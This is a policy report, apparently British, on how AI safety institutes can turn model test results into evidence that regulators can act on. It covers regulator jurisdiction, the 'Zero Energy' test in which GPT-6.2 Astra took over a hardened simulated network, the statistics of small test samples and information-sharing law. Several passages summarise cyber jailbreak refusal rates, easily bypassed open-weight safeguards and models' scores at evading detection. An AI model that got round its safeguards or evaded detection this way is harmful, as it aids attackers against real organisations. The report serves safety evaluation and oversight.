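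The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly concerns essential services and their technology providers, but it may soon cover AI developers too. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). An amendment of 19 October on AI cyber incidents will need further regulations and consultation with industry (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Commons was considering the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November (Business Quarter (2026), *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*). Until the new rules are in force, several regulators can act on a hacking result, but only against the organisations that might be attacked.

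### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

For this finding, the obvious party is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which may or may not have built the model. The obvious law is the Online Safety Act. Whether it applies depends on how the product works. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets all of these conditions:

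- users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other;
- it does not search several websites or databases to answer;
- it cannot generate pornography.

The Act can therefore cover a model in one product but not the same model in another. AISI should record which product it tested and whether web search was on, because Ofcom's power to act can depend on those details, even though they may matter little to a researcher measuring how a model responds to a suicidal user.

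The government is trying to close the gap, using a power it took in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. On 8 December it opened a consultation on how to use that power. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to lay regulations later that year. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport plans to require providers to estimate how likely their chatbots are to generate illegal content, and then reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine providers that did not, as it already can with services covered by the Online Safety Act.

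Ofcom enforces duties about providers' systems, so a single chatbot reply, however harmful, is weak evidence of a breach. Measuring how often the chatbot encourages self-harm, and under what conditions, is more useful because Ofcom can compare the results with the provider's own risk assessment.

Sometimes a regulator can prove a different breach more easily than the harm an institute found. Ofcom has investigated Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, over its age checks (Wiggin), and in November 2025 it fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site for having no age checks. An institute that finds a chatbot harming children should tell Ofcom if it also noticed that testers could use the chatbot without giving their age.

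Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that territorial jurisdiction was a bigger problem with small, risky providers than with large ones, which have staff, investment and customers in the UK to protect. As of February 2026, Ofcom had not tested its power to seek a court order blocking a service.

### A model giving clinical advice

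Medicine is one of the few fields where the law places duties on the maker of the software. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says AI used for a "medical purpose" very probably counts as a medical device, which must meet the UK's medical device regulations before it goes on the market (Bird & Bird). The MHRA can restrict an unsafe device or have it withdrawn. A foreign manufacturer normally needs a representative in the UK, whom the regulator can contact.

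The difficulty is showing that the product has a medical purpose, which depends largely on what the manufacturer claims in labels, instructions and advertising. A tool sold for diagnosing skin cancer plainly has one. A developer that tells users its general chatbot is not a doctor has a good argument that the chatbot doesn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. AISI's evidence should therefore include the company's marketing as well as the chatbot's wrong answers. If the company advertises the chatbot for health questions, the MHRA could use that as evidence of a medical purpose.

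Even when the product is a medical device, the current rules may impose few requirements on it. Some medical software is in Class I, the lowest-risk category, where manufacturers largely certify their own products. The MHRA has proposed moving AI products into higher classes, but by early 2026 no binding change had followed.

Hospitals and doctors are accountable too. Kevin Fong, an anaesthetist, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2025 that he remains responsible for interpreting a heart tracing when a machine suggests an interpretation. He was unsure how to divide responsibility when a doctor cannot see how an AI system reached its answer. If AISI finds that a tool used in an English hospital is unsafe, it might therefore need to tell the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, as well as the MHRA.

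### A model that helps with a biological weapon

In his annual threat update in October 2026, the head of MI5 described hostile actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) took up the warning the following month. A finding on this subject could be the most serious that AISI ever makes, but no UK regulator has a suitable power to act on it.

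Anyone who develops a biological weapon commits a crime, and laboratories that hold dangerous organisms must follow safety and security rules. Neither law has provisions on an AI model that explains how to do the work. The police can investigate a user who seems to be planning an attack, but a test result doesn't identify a suspect. The Health and Safety Executive can inspect laboratories but has no reason to inspect an AI company.

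One of the ten gaps the committee identified in the UK's framework is the lack of any power to restrict or halt the release of a model. AISI can still report a finding to the developer, which may fix the problem voluntarily, and to ministers, who can seek new powers.

The table sets out the answers for all four findings.

| Question | Breaks into networks | Encourages self-harm | Gives clinical advice | Helps with a biological weapon |
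|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Services stop, thieves take data | Suicide or injury | Wrong diagnosis or treatment | Mass casualties |
| Answerable party | Organisation running the network; intruder | Provider of the chatbot | Manufacturer; hospital or doctor | User |
| Law | Financial resilience, network security and data protection rules | Online Safety Act, depending on the product's features | Medical device regulations, if it has a medical purpose | Criminal law |
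| Reach | UK organisations, but not yet the developer | Services with UK users; small foreign ones are hard to punish | Products on the UK market | Developer owes no relevant duty, wherever it is |
| Proof and remedy | Weak defences at a named organisation; orders and fines | Poor risk assessment or protections; fines, blocking by court order | Unsafe or non-compliant device; withdrawal | Evidence against a person; prosecution |
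| Regulators able to act | Several, including the Bank of England, FCA, Ofcom and ICO | One (Ofcom), or none for some standalone chatbots | One for the product (MHRA), another for the hospital | None |

Where the answer is "several", the regulators also need to agree which of them will take the lead.

### What the regulators told Parliament

On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act in Great Britain. None of them can approve or refuse a new AI product before its release. Breeze said Ofcom's powers over AI cover deployment and particular uses, within the sectors Parliament has given it.

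The regulators differ greatly in staff and budget. Breeze said Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. Ofcom has an estimated 150,000 online services to regulate, or one AI expert for every 2,500, though most of those services will never need one. The EHRC's annual budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, called a 35% cut over the last ten years. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its 2025 spending review, but she said it never did so with the EHRC.

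Stephenson said the EHRC's main problem with AI bias was capacity. It can demand the data behind a system that appears to discriminate, but someone then has to analyse that data. An institute that finds bias in a hiring tool would therefore help the EHRC most by doing some of the analysis itself. Ofcom needs this help less and might benefit more from early access to the finding.

Some fields have no regulator that could act on a finding. Birtwistle listed recruitment, employment and much of the public sector, including benefits and tax administration. Stephenson gave the example of HM Revenue and Customs, which had tried to use AI to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, the people had not left permanently. A count of 13 regulators therefore makes their coverage of the economy look wider than it is.

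The witnesses and the committee drew different conclusions. Malcolm said the ICO had sufficient powers, and the others mostly asked for money and better coordination. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for an AI bill and a single regulator, because existing regulators cannot test a system before release or prevent its release. Both can be right, because the witnesses were judging whether they could do their existing jobs, while the committee was also considering risks that no regulator is responsible for. Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about the regulation of foundation models, the general-purpose models that AISI tests. More money for regulators may be enough for a finding about a deployed product, but it would not be enough for one about an unreleased model.

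### The same findings in the United States

CAISSI would get different answers to the same questions, mainly because American consumer law is broader and states have more power.

A chatbot that encourages self-harm could come under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. This applies whether or not the chatbot searches the web. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to answer questions about the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. State attorneys general can also bring cases under their states' consumer laws.

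If a finding concerns hacking, US federal bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, without waiting for the Treasury to designate them. The US regulates clinical advice much as the UK does, in that the Food and Drug Administration also asks what use the manufacturer intends. Congress has exempted some software that supports a doctor's decision, provided the doctor can review the basis for the software's recommendation.

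No federal regulator has a clear power over a model that can help people make biological weapons. But California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A test result from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could show that a developer had not done what its plan promised. The law does not ban dangerous models, so a developer that follows a weak plan is less likely to be penalized than one that breaks a strong plan.

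### Common mistakes

An institute in a hurry will tend to choose the regulator it knows best, which may not have the power to act. For example, AISI might send its research on how conversational AI persuades people to Ofcom, the UK's best-known regulator of online harm. But Breeze told the committee that Ofcom has no power over legal misinformation, except where it falls within the Act's protections for children, and that he knew of no other UK organisation that regulates it. The research might help Ofcom's staff understand the problem, but AISI should not expect enforcement.

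An institute can waste even more effort if it ignores where a law applies. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Getty Images sued Stability AI, a developer of image models, for copying its pictures, but had to drop its claim about training by the time of the trial because there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Some British laws, such as the Online Safety Act and data protection law, can apply to foreign companies with users in the UK. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described most of the firms that develop the most advanced models as outside the UK's jurisdiction, which is true of powers to control development. In October 2025 the ICO won an appeal against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but Clearview got permission to appeal again that December. An institute should check each law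 separately and expect a well-funded company to contest the answer.

A regulator may lack jurisdiction for other reasons. From December 2023 the CMA investigated five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, and concluded that it lacked jurisdiction to examine four of them in depth. It took 15 months to reach that conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. AISI should ask a regulator's lawyers about jurisdiction before it spends months preparing evidence for that regulator.

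Institutes can also mistake guidance for a power to act. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law or what it considers good practice, so a company that ignores it may not have broken any rule. Ofgem, the energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025, and the FCA has set out how its existing rules apply to firms that use AI. By early 2026 neither had taken enforcement action over AI, and the FCA's chief executive had said it would not pursue firms every time something went wrong. AISI should ask the regulator which section of which Act it would rely on if the company refused to cooperate. If the regulator cannot name one, AISI can expect better guidance at most.

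## Turning a test result into evidence a regulator can use

After the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC, the national cyber agency, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A bank supervisor needs more specific information, namely which questions to put to banks now and whether any bank is breaking a rule. AISI's result helps with the first but provides almost no evidence on the second.

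### From capability to harm

Five separate claims lie between a test and a harmed customer, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Capability: the model can do something dangerous in a test.
2. Behaviour with safeguards on: it still does so with the developer's protections in place.
3. Availability: people who might misuse it can get hold of it.
4. Use in the sector: somebody is using it in, or against, the firms a regulator supervises.
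5. Harm: people lose money, data or their health as a result.

AISI most often measures capability, usually with safeguards off. Developers publish some figures on safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's protections, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The chance of a successful attack on Astra could be lower or higher than 8.5%. It could be lower because an attack lasting many hours takes a long series of requests, so getting one through isn't enough. It could be higher because an attacker can rephrase a refused request until OpenAI closes the account. The best way to estimate the chance is to repeat the hacking test with safeguards on.

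Availability depends on the developer's terms and on what its competitors release. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter limits on risky cyber help and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. Those limits don't apply to open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that these models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to them. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which roughly indicates when an ability will be available to anyone.

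AI use in a sector can change just as quickly. In September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were running automated hacking tools, built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

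That doesn't confirm the Zero Energy result, because the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, whereas the models in AISI's test did original security research. A bank that fixes familiar weaknesses promptly has a good defence against the attacks the NCSC described, but this may not be enough against models that can do such research.

Regulators hold most of the evidence on harm because firms report serious incidents to them, and AISI rarely sees those reports. AISI can establish the first two claims and part of the third, but a regulator has to supply the evidence for the rest.

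### What AISI tested in Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. It worked with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and runs its corporate, management and research systems as three separate Windows domains, so that breaking into one does not automatically give an intruder access to the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software monitors each machine for attacks.

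Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login. AISI told it to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can often use in its place. AISI gave no other guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
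| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. The median is a better guide to what an attacker would normally pay. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) called the result a rapid advance since April, when Mythos finished the easier network.

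Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a well-defended company. The safeguards were off, and nobody was monitoring or responding to alerts. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored login details, because they did not work well inside a simulation. The software patches dated from before September 2026. Because of the setup error, a wrongly configured router also let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network. The models therefore effectively started with a foothold and could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.

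Other conditions may have made the test harder. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. It also thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found that the older Astra model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In AISI's later tests, the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run. Differences in the targets, starting access or budgets may explain the conflicting results. A regulator should ask what each tester meant by "hardened" rather than treat it as a standard measure.

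Irregular's work also helps with something AISI left out of Zero Energy, which had no security team. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. These results suggest that models have become better at breaking in but not much better at hiding, which makes the lack of a security team the most important gap in Zero Energy.

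### How much twelve successes prove

A model with a perfect score on a small number of runs may still fail fairly often. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*. A 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the value of *p* for which *pⁿ* = 0.025. For ten successes in ten runs, that limit is 0.025^(1/10), or about 69%.

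| Successes in a row | Lowest true success rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 12 | 74% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes therefore support a claim that its success rate is at least 74%. To claim at least 90%, AISI would need 36 successes in a row. Those runs would be inexpensive, at about $6,000 at the median price, but they might use up much of the time a developer allows before release.

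AISI should also report runs that did not finish. It left out a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra that was cut short by an infrastructure fault, which is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the lower bound on the model's success rate from 72% to 62%. Results in the middle of the range are even less precise. Mythos finished AISI's earlier network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%.

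The same arithmetic applies to failures. A model that fails all ten runs of a test could still have a success rate of up to 31%, so AISI cannot tell a regulator on that evidence alone that the model is unable to do the task. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the harm. A hacker can try again, and at a success rate of 69%, three independent attempts would give about a 97% chance of at least one success, provided that nobody notices the failures. The difference between 69% and 100% costs that hacker a few hundred dollars. But a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain may ask only once, and even if a health regulator saw ten correct answers out of ten, the chatbot could still be wrong almost a third of the time.

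None of these intervals covers the biggest uncertainty, which is how the model would do on a different network. Twelve runs on Zero Energy show only how reliably the model beats that network, and more runs on it would not help. To measure performance on other networks, AISI would have to vary the network it tests on.

### What a bank supervisor may conclude

A supervisor may reasonably conclude that an attacker who has this model without its safeguards and a foothold in a small, carefully configured Windows network could take over that network within a day or two, for a few hundred dollars. The result also suggests that good configuration may not be enough without people to spot an intruder.

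A supervisor cannot conclude from the result that any particular bank has weak defences or that a paying customer could carry out the attack. The result also does not show whether the model would get past a bank's security team or how likely such an attack is. But dismissing the result because of its caveats would be just as wrong, since some of them describe conditions at real banks. Many firms have machines that have missed recent patches, and intruders often get a first foothold by stealing an employee's password.

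Most of the caveats can be turned into questions for banks.

| Condition in the test | Question for a bank |
|---|---|
| No security team | How long does it take a person to respond to an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday? |
| Access to internal services from the start | What could an intruder reach from one employee's computer? |
| Some Windows protections off | Which of your systems run without them, and why? |
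| Older patches | How quickly do you install an urgent patch on critical systems? |
| No cloud services | Which important services would fail if an intruder controlled your cloud accounts? |

The missing safeguards are a question for OpenAI and AISI, because a bank has no way of checking them.

### A trial with 153 novices

The opposite risk is that a regulator takes too much comfort from a result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight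 weeks, using harmless materials, without instructions or a teacher.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), even though such models had scored well on written biology tests, where some had outperformed experts. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

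However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and at almost every intermediate step, more of them got that far. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. "No significant difference" therefore means that a very large effect was unlikely but a modest one was quite possible.

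The researchers warned against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were beginners, and the trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. The models date from mid-2025, so they are well over a year old for a regulator reading the results in December 2026.

Still, the trial came closer to measuring harm than Zero Energy did, because it tested what people achieved with a model, not what the model achieved alone. The trial took eight weeks, and its results came out six months after it ended. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, according to Constantin, and published within three weeks. Evidence about people is usually more relevant to a regulator but slower to arrive. An institute needs both kinds of evidence, and it should use the quick tests to choose which slow studies are worth funding.

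CAISSI is working on better methods for studies that measure "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from AI. On 24 November it published a draft guide, which is open for public comment until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Regulators who expect to rely on these studies should tell CAISSI what they need while it is still drafting the guide.

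### What a finding should contain

Institutes write their technical reports for other testers. A regulator needs a document of at most two pages that a supervisor can read without help and a lawyer can check. It should cover eight items, which the table fills in for Zero Energy as AISI might have done for the financial regulators.

| Item | Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Model version | Pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra; the public version has tighter safeguards |
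| Date | Tests on 10–13 November 2026; results on 1 December |
| Safeguard state | Cyber safeguards off |
| Test conditions | One small, hardened Windows network without cloud services; automated defences only; a setup error gave access to internal services |
| Uncertainty | 12 successes in 12 runs, so a true rate of at least 74% on this network; no estimate for other networks |
| Not tested | Safeguards on; evading a security team; cloud systems; helping a human attacker |
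| Who should act | Financial regulators, by asking banks about detection and recovery; OpenAI, by testing its safeguards against the same attack |
| Expiry date | 31 January 2027 |

The model version matters because developers change their products often. A figure measured with safeguards on may be out of date within weeks if OpenAI alters them, but a result with safeguards off will stay valid longer. A regulator who quotes the finding to a company should expect the lawyers to ask whether the company still offers that version.

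Institutes should write the "not tested" line first and make it specific, though they will be tempted to leave it vague. If supervisors know that AISI never tested the model against a security team, they will ask banks about their own security teams. They may miss the gap if they have to work it out from a technical report.

Under "Who should act", the institute should name a body and an action, after checking that the body has a power it can use. If a finding is addressed to regulators in general, each of them can easily leave it to the others.

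The expiry date is the least familiar item. AISI was already reporting on GPT-6 Astra in September, and that model also solved Zero Energy. If open-weight models take at least four months to catch up, anyone might be able to download one with a similar ability as early as January 2027. The claim that safeguards and vetting limit who can do this would then need checking again. On the expiry date, AISI should renew, revise or withdraw the finding. The danger can remain after a finding expires, and in this case it would probably have grown.

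AISI should also put a sentence at the top that a regulator can quote without distorting the result, such as "With its safeguards off and a foothold inside the network, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a small, well-configured company network in all 12 attempts, with no security team to stop it." Otherwise, people will quote the headline about five hours and $50.

### The case for testing in context

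The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued since 2024 that evaluating a model by itself can show only a limited amount about safety. A system's safety depends on who uses it, for what purpose, with what supervision, and who bears the consequences of a mistake. The institute therefore wants testers to cover the products that companies build on these models, in the settings where people use them, and to work with the sector regulators who know those settings.

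Both studies above support testing in context. Models that did well on written biology questions did not help many more beginners complete the laboratory work, and a simulated network without defenders cannot show how a bank would cope with an attack. Testing in context would also give regulators evidence about the organisations they oversee, which a test of the model alone rarely does.

An institute cannot staff every sector. If AISI shared its 100 or so technical staff evenly among the 13 regulators with a remit relating to AI, each would get seven or eight people, and nobody would be left to test new models. The Zero Energy simulation took five months to build and represents only one kind of company. Hospitals, insurers, schools and energy suppliers would each need their own simulations and specialists who understand the work, and the simulations would go out of date.

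Institutes would also have reason to keep some general tests even with unlimited budgets. A single measurement of a model's hacking ability is useful to the regulators of banks, telephone companies and hospitals. Some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, do not belong to any one sector, so an institute that ran only sector-specific tests would miss them.

The reply is a convincing argument against AISI doing all of this testing itself, but not against testing in context, because regulators and firms can do much of the work.

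### Sharing the work with regulators

In a joint test, the institute would bring the model and the expertise to get the best out of it, and the regulator would bring a realistic scenario. For example, AISI and the Bank of England could adapt Zero Energy by adding cloud accounts, current patches and a team of defenders. AISI already plans to give models two starting points in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. That would show a supervisor whether a bank should worry more about keeping intruders out or about containing them.

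The regulator should decide before the test how it would respond to different results. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance so that they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards. A supervisor could similarly commit to questioning banks if the model reaches the payment system undetected in more than, say, one run in ten. AISI would then know how many runs it needs, and the regulator would find it harder to ignore an unwelcome result. Agreeing on all this takes time that a pre-release test seldom allows, so joint tests are better suited to models already on the market.

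Secondments cost less and help with the ordinary findings that nobody will build a special test for. A bank supervisor working at AISI could have pointed out, before Zero Energy ran, that any bank would first object to the lack of a security team. AISI might not have been able to add one, but it could have planned for the objection.

Regulators also run their own testing schemes. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into a financial firm's live systems. These exercises include a real security team, real employees and the patches the firm has actually installed, all of which Zero Energy lacked. AISI could tell the testers which techniques the models used and how long they took, and the testers could then try the same approach on a bank. Any weakness they found would be evidence about a named firm, which AISI cannot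 produce alone. CBEST exercises take months, however, so by the end the techniques being tested may come from the previous generation of models.

In 2025 the FCA opened AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems with real customers while in contact with the regulator. The MHRA's AI Airlock, which began in 2024, examines how AI medical devices perform and what evidence their makers should provide. Both schemes involve only a few volunteers, who are likely to be more careful than other firms, so they are better for learning what to look for than for catching offenders.

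AISI can support such schemes without sending many people. A regulator or its contractors could use the Inspect software to run AISI's published tests on a product that a firm uses, with the firm's instructions and safeguards in place. AISI would then need to help interpret the results, which takes far less time than running every test.

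## Passing findings to regulators lawfully

Suppose AISI wants to send the Bank of England its two-page finding on Zero Energy, which includes details that OpenAI has not made public. AISI's lawyers first have to check the agreement with OpenAI, any personal data in the test records and the security classification. They also have to consider what happens if a journalist later asks the Bank for a copy.

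### What can hold a finding back

Trade secrets are the most common obstacle. Under UK regulations of 2018, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, if it has commercial value because of that, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The workings of a safeguard or the launch date of an unreleased model could qualify. AISI learns such things under its access agreements, and if it broke the terms by passing them on, the developer could sue for damages or ask a court to block the disclosure. A test score that AISI measured itself is less obviously the developer's secret, but the agreement may still make it confidential.

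English courts allow some disclosures of confidential information to regulators in the public interest. In *Woolgar v Chief Constable of Sussex* (1999), the Court of Appeal let the police give a nurse's confidential interview to her professional regulator, which was considering whether she was fit to practise. AISI could make the same argument for disclosing a finding about a serious danger. A clause in each access agreement that lets AISI share results in confidence with named regulators would be much safer, though some developers will resist it.

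Personal data is easier to handle because it rarely needs to leave the institute. If a model outputs people's home addresses, AISI can report how often this happened and include one example with the details blacked out. The ICO might need the full records. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, other legal restrictions on disclosure do not stop anyone from giving the ICO information it needs to do its job, except for some material covered by surveillance law.

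Classification is harder to work around. The UK government marks its information Official, Secret or Top Secret, and AISI might mark a step-by-step account of a biological test Secret or Top Secret. Only cleared staff could then read it. Even a cleared supervisor could do little with it, because she could not show it to the bank she was questioning, and a company facing a fine would normally have a right to see the evidence. AISI should therefore first write an unclassified version that states what the model did and under what conditions, and keep the method in a separate document.

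Developers worry about freedom of information law because journalists can request a finding from every body that holds a copy. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the Cabinet Office and all four DRCF regulators, and normally gives them 20 working days to answer a request. But a copy may be better protected from disclosure with a regulator than with AISI. The Act exempts information that another law forbids a body to disclose, which includes information covered by the regulators' secrecy laws. The exemption for information received in confidence also fits a regulator better, because the regulator received the finding from somebody else, whereas AISI produced it. AISI might have to rely on the exemption for commercial interests, which does not apply if the public interest in disclosure is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding the information.

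### How an information gateway works

An information gateway is a legal provision that lets one public body pass confidential information to another, as an exception to a secrecy rule. Parliament gives regulators strong powers to demand information from companies and, in return, makes it a crime for officials to disclose what they learn. Without exceptions, a regulator could not warn another agency, so each law lists the disclosures it permits.

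Before using a gateway, an official has to check whether the regulator received the information under this law, whether the law permits disclosure to this recipient and for this purpose, and whether the recipient needs all of the information or only a summary. The secrecy rule usually binds the recipient too, so the recipient also commits a crime by passing the information on without permission. A gateway permits disclosure but does not require it, so a regulator can generally refuse to share information.

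The same pattern appears in the laws that bind the DRCF's members, with different details.

| Law | Information protected | Who may share it, and for what purpose | Maximum penalty for unlawful disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | What the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority receive about a person or firm for their work under the Act | The regulators may tell anyone if this helps them do their own job, or tell bodies on a Treasury list to help with the functions listed for each | Two years in prison and a fine |
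| Enterprise Act 2002, Part 9 | What the CMA and other public authorities obtain about people or businesses under competition and consumer law | The authority may disclose it to carry out its own statutory functions, or to help someone else carry out functions under listed laws | Two years in prison and a fine |
| Communications Act 2003, section 393 | What Ofcom obtains about a particular business by using its powers, including those in the Online Safety Act | Ofcom may disclose it to carry out its own functions, or to help ministers, the CMA and other listed bodies carry out listed functions | Two years in prison and a fine |
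| Data Protection Act 2018, section 132 | What the ICO obtains in its work about identifiable people or businesses | The ICO may disclose it with consent, to carry out its functions, for legal proceedings, or where the public interest makes this necessary | A fine |

In each case the regulator can disclose information to further its own work. An FCA supervisor who finds a strange pattern of attacks on a bank could show it to AISI because she needs help interpreting it, but not simply because AISI would find it useful for research. She should write down her reason before disclosing anything, because it matters as much as the content.

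Because the penalties fall on individual officials, those who are unsure whether a disclosure is lawful have a strong personal reason to refuse, whatever the benefit to the public. The financial services law has a defence for a person who did not know the information was confidential and took reasonable care, but few people want to rely on it. A list of pre-approved purposes, agreed with the regulator's lawyers, would probably lead officials to share more information than a general appeal to cooperate.

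### Where AISI stands

None of these gateways names AISI. It is part of a government department, and Parliament has never given it functions of its own, so it cannot be listed as a body with statutory functions, as the CMA can. AISI's staff work for ministers, and Ofcom may disclose information to ministers, but only to help with the functions the law lists. Testing AI models does not obviously match any of those functions.

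This makes it difficult for AISI to receive information, but not to send it. The secrecy rules in the table cover information that regulators obtain, and AISI's test results do not come from a regulator. A statutory body needs a power in its founding law for whatever it does, but AISI, as part of a government department, can generally do anything an ordinary person could, as long as no law forbids it. It therefore needs no gateway to send a finding to the FCA or anyone else, provided it respects its contracts, data protection law and the classification rules.

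If the FCA receives a finding from AISI for the purposes of its work, and the finding contains unpublished information about OpenAI, the secrecy rule applies to it from then on. Unless a legal gateway allows the disclosure, the FCA could forward the finding to Ofcom only with the consent of both AISI, which supplied it, and OpenAI, which it is about. AISI could avoid this by sending the finding to both regulators on the same day. The rule doesn't cover what AISI has already published, so AISI should publish as much as it can and keep only the remaining details confidential.

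Information that regulators share with AISI also has weaker legal protection. An FCA official who leaks a bank's secrets can go to prison under financial services law, but no equivalent offence covers everything a regulator might tell AISI. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers only certain subjects, such as security, defence and crime. AISI can promise careful handling in an agreement, but the agreement cannot create a criminal penalty, so regulators may reasonably share less.

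### Five ways to pass a finding on

Publishing a report is the weakest route in law, but it reaches the most people. AISI needs no regulator's permission to publish, and every regulator in the country can read the report, quote it to a company and discuss it with other regulators. Publication also leaves a record. However, a public report has to omit details that the developer insists on keeping secret or that might help an attacker, and a supervisor may need those details. AISI published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, so a regulator that relied on the report alone learned about the problem after the firms it supervises could already use the model.

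A confidential briefing can take place before release and go into much more detail, including which defences the models got past. It takes a few days to arrange. But only the people in the room know what AISI told them, and they cannot easily act on it. A supervisor who asks a bank an unusually specific question may reveal what she was told, and if she changes jobs, she takes the knowledge with her. AISI should follow each briefing with a written note that states which parts the regulator may use in its dealings with firms.

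A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between bodies on how they will cooperate. Regulators routinely sign them, as the FCA and the ICO have done with each other. A useful memorandum between AISI and a regulator would name a contact on each side, state how the regulator will store the material, set a deadline for acknowledging a finding and list the purposes for which each side may share. Staff would then not need to consult lawyers about every message. However, a memorandum usually has no legal force. It cannot authorise a disclosure that a secrecy law forbids or release AISI from a contract, and neither side can sue if the other stops replying. It may also outlast the government structure it was written for. AISI's memorandum with its Australian counterpart was about two months old when Burnham abolished the department AISI belonged to.

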